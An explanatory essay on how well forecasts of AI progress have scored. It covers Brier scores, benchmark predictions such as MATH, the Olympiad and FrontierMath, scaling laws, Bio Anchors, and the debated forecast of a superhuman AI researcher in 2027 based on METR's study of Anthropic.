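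For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil would ignore current systems and start from the human brain. By his estimates, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. AI developers already use that much computing, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and people had used perhaps 10³⁰ on AI. Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by 2030. If the amount needed to find the method is equally likely to be at any power of ten between 30 and 45, the chance of finding it by then is 3/15, or 20%, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The estimate depends almost entirely on the even spread, which is a guess.

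Erdil's approach, published in March 2025, also gives an order in which AI should overtake people at different tasks. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, but very little time to improve scientific reasoning. People should therefore be hardest to beat at seeing and easiest to beat at science, even though a well-known study had treated scientific skill as protection against language models. The mathematical proofs and visual errors of 2026 both fit this order well. Epoch's own tests fit it less well, because AI was still much worse at choosing good research questions than at proving theorems, although both skills are equally recent in evolutionary terms.

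## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasters have many more chances to be right or wrong about AI progress than they had about protein structure prediction. Researchers publish new test scores every few months, and several organisations have collected dated forecasts of these scores since 2021.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. For one question, it is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N questions, it is the average:

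Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the forecaster's score is their average, about 0.047. Lower scores are better. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains, perfect foresight scores 0, an answer of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

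Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

The term q(1 − q) depends on the events, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only one event in twenty happens, someone who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Metaculus users averaged 0.146 on AI questions from 2018 and 2019. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who had the best records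 in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model tested. The last two scores come from the same comparison and show a real gap, but the higher Metaculus score may only mean that its questions were harder.

### MATH and the Olympiad

In March 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of problems from school math competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9% of them. They calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, far more than anyone could build.

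Later that year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of forecasters to predict the scores. They were more optimistic than Hendrycks's trend, expecting 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the result fell "in the far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and experts he had talked to had also expected less. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

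The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than MATH. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, each gave a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to 169 superforecasters and domain experts in a tournament. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold.

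| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | 0.71 or better |

All of these forecasts scored worse than 50% would have, but that doesn't make 50% a sensible forecast to make in 2021. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a factor of two in the odds, because Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%.

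A factor of two between forecasts this low has little effect on their average scores. Suppose 8% was the best possible estimate. Compared with a forecaster who says 8%, one who says 16% gets a Brier score that is worse by 0.019 if the event doesn't happen and better by 0.14 if it does. On average, the 8% forecaster leads by only 0.0064 per question. It would take about 180 independent questions like this one for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

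Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025. The outcome favored his forecast, because DeepMind's model and a similar one from OpenAI both failed on the last problem of the 2025 Olympiad, which counted as the hardest under his rule.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. On MATH, the Olympiad and two other AI tests, domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One general advance in language models could make the forecasts on all four tests wrong, so these results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

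Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, so part of their advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

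Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everybody's forecasts did much better, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### FrontierMath and eighteen months of forecasts

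FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answer in a shorter-range survey, about the end of 2025, was basically right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The actual FrontierMath score was 40%, so these forecasters must have expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026.

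Todd (2026) reviewed this forecast and many others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The time horizon in the table is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
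| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

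Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd himself put the chance of a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The ranking is plausible, but company leaders could see the scores of unreleased models. A superforecaster who was wrong in 2025 may have interpreted the published evidence just as well as a chief executive who was right. Todd mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, where AI has moved fastest. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were correct.

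Correct forecasts about mathematics may also be lucky guesses. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success on major open problems, a prediction he made in July 2025. We'd need to see Schmidt's other forecasts to judge whether this one was luck.

### What scaling laws predict

AI researchers can predict one quantity much better than any in that table. A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. At a loss of L, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as the model and its training grow. The best-known version, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, is

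L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. From a few hundred training runs, they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss is in the last term, so Gopher needed more text rather than more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computing. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94 before the terms are rounded, and Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher.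 Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fit the original data poorly and estimated rather different ones, but the formula's general form held up.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. We cannot use the formula to predict that a drop of about 0.06 in loss would come with a 7.6-point gain.

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems. However, the trend was misleading for a task called Hindsight Neglect, which involved judging whether a bet had been worth taking, given its odds, when the result suggested otherwise. Larger models had been doing worse at this task, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

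In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes, then rose quickly as models got larger.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how the test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time then scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for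 partly correct answers, many of the jumps disappeared.

This explains some jumps and suggests tracking the smoother measure. But forecasters often still need to predict the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with nine out of ten digits right is useless to people who want a correct one. To predict that score, they need to know how the smooth measure will grow and how many steps the task takes.

The dispute has since narrowed, because both sides accept that loss improves smoothly and that some test scores don't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to predict test scores from loss and found that the simple relationship held in only 39% of cases. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and next-token loss doesn't measure that improvement. Researchers have begun to fit separate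 curves for reinforcement learning, with some success within a single training method.

Many forecasters now combine dozens of tests into one index, where the jumps on individual tests partly cancel out. An index makes a better trend line, but the rate of improvement can still change. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models had been improving on such an index about twice as fast as before.

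### Why so many forecasts ran slow

Forecasters can underestimate the speed of AI progress because they compare AI with the wrong earlier cases, assume that current methods will stay the same, expect too little investment, or don't foresee a new training method. The final error usually doesn't show which of these caused it. A forecast that gives a separate number for each input is more useful because readers can check each number.

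Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report of 2020 is the best example. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI and how fast the available supply would grow, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data. She was close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%. Over five years, her rate compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and the later one to a 243-fold gain.

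This forecast was too slow mainly because it underestimated progress in algorithms, rather than growth in spending. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came largely from a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match one 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, on the plausible ground that progress towards a broad goal should be slower than progress on a narrow test. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching the 2012 network had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the frontier had plenty, so it was the wrong comparison. Cotra had also written at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her inputs can already be scored, although the date she forecast is still open.

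The gain on MATH can be broken down in a similar way. Google's network PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. Further training on scientific and mathematical text turned it into Minerva and raised the score to 33.6%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 50.3%. The network stayed the same size throughout, about 10²³ times smaller than Hendrycks's trend required. Size still mattered, since without this last step a version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 14%, compared with 33.6% for the large one. The result required both a large network and a better way to use it, neither of which forecasters had seen in 2021.

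Todd made his formal forecasts in August 2025, when companies had been selling models trained to reason at length for almost a year, so his misses can't be explained by the method being secret. He gives two other reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know if it would stay fast or fall back, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as tiny, when on the curve he now uses it is as big a step as from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. These are his own explanations, given after the fact, but they are specific enough for other people to test on their own forecasts.

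We have better evidence of how people reasoned about Cybench, because some forecasters wrote down their reasoning in advance. Epoch AI looked at a few dozen of these explanations. Some forecasters said the test was hard, without projecting the trend in its scores forward. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. These forecasters may have judged the models' abilities well but been wrong about the companies.

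Investment is therefore the weakest of the four explanations, at least for the forecasts whose errors can be traced to a cause. The early misses came mostly from methods that didn't exist yet or hadn't been applied to the task, while the misses of 2025 came more from forecasters doubting a trend that was already visible.

### Forecasts that ran fast

Some well-known forecasts instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

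Three of these four are company leaders, the group that does best in Todd's review. The website and the review conflict mainly because they score predictions differently. The website marks a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its date, whereas Todd measures how late it was. A leader who promises something in six months and delivers it in twelve fails the website's test, but has a much smaller timing error than a researcher who said 2054. The website also features the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

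A forecaster can also predict AI's performance on a test almost correctly but be quite wrong about its effect on a job. In radiology, AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but a radiologist's job includes much more than reading scans, and hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, the scenario would be about three months ahead of events after sixteen months, which is a small error compared with most in this field. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

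Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the error is much larger for practical work. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can complete. On research work at these companies, the length is far shorter than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies, and at OpenAI it grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicted. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam's data cover only a few months and don't include Anthropic, but they come from the kind of work that the most dramatic forecasts are about.

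### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his median was November 2027.

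One of the simpler methods in the August update shows how much these dates depend on a few guesses. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a multiple of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If it doubled every 3.6 months instead, the date would be November 2027. With five-month doublings but a starting multiple of only 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured in a study, the date would be May 2029.

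The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), made a much bigger change. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

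Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of a figure that high by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

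They then extended several trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on a general index of ability | July or December 2027 |
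| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on information from one company. Outsiders also can't check much of that information, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

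The estimate of a doubling is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

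A surprising measurement should change a forecast only to the extent that the measurement is reliable. Someone who fully believed the August model would have started at odds of 24 to 1 against a speed-up of 1.7 or more. METR's findings would bring those odds to even only if they were 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as without one. It is doubtful that the evidence is that strong, given the range of estimates and the redactions. The forecasters can fairly reply that they never fully believed the model, and that the surprise may be due to a flaw in it.

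Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but then had doubts. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but not in the computing used for experiments. If computing for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress could speed up by 24% without any extra help from AI. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even 7 times as fast would imply that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models.

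OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in their own work, and less in overall progress. The question measures only the gain since GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so AI's total effect must be larger. It is still better than asking researchers how many times faster AI makes them, because they have to say what they would give up.

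Tadepalli points out that METR didn't study the separate step from automating AI research to automating every other kind of expert work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi, who is sympathetic to the update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

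Suppose one forecaster gives a breakthrough a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. If it doesn't arrive, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, but the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only two (0.8/0.4), or one bit, as in the Olympiad bet. Zvi makes the same point in *AI #194* with the 2016 American election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver should have lost only a little credibility.

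These observations would count against the November forecast:

1. At the end of 2027, leading AI companies still depend on human researchers to choose what to work on and to judge the results. The definition turns on a choice that no company will actually face, so the best evidence would be surveys like OpenAI's. If researchers say they would rather lose their AI models than most of their colleagues, the forecast has failed.

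2. Nothing much has happened by the middle of 2027. Someone who puts 60% on 2027, spread evenly over the year, should be down to 43% by the end of June if there is no superhuman researcher and no other news. The February date from the filtered model would be in trouble much sooner.

3. A repeat of METR's study finds that progress has stopped accelerating. This would hurt the methods that rely on AI speeding up its own improvement. The straight-line method would survive it, because it assumes no further acceleration, but would fail if progress fell back to its old rate.

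4. The 2026 speed-up shrinks on a second look, for instance because Anthropic turns out to have greatly increased its computing for experiments, or because its newest models do less well on tests that outsiders run.

5. Companies with much less automated research keep up. Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent return to the front as a sign of this, since its reported results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

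6. A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, but by the end of the year AI still can't match top experts in fields where data are scarce or results are slow to check. This would count only against the forecast about all expert work, and not very heavily, since that one was never far from even odds.

If progress is deliberately slowed, the first forecast would no longer apply, so it couldn't be counted as wrong. The forecasters and their critics would do well to agree now on how large a slowdown has to be to count, because if 2027 passes without major advances, each side will have a reason to prefer a different answer.
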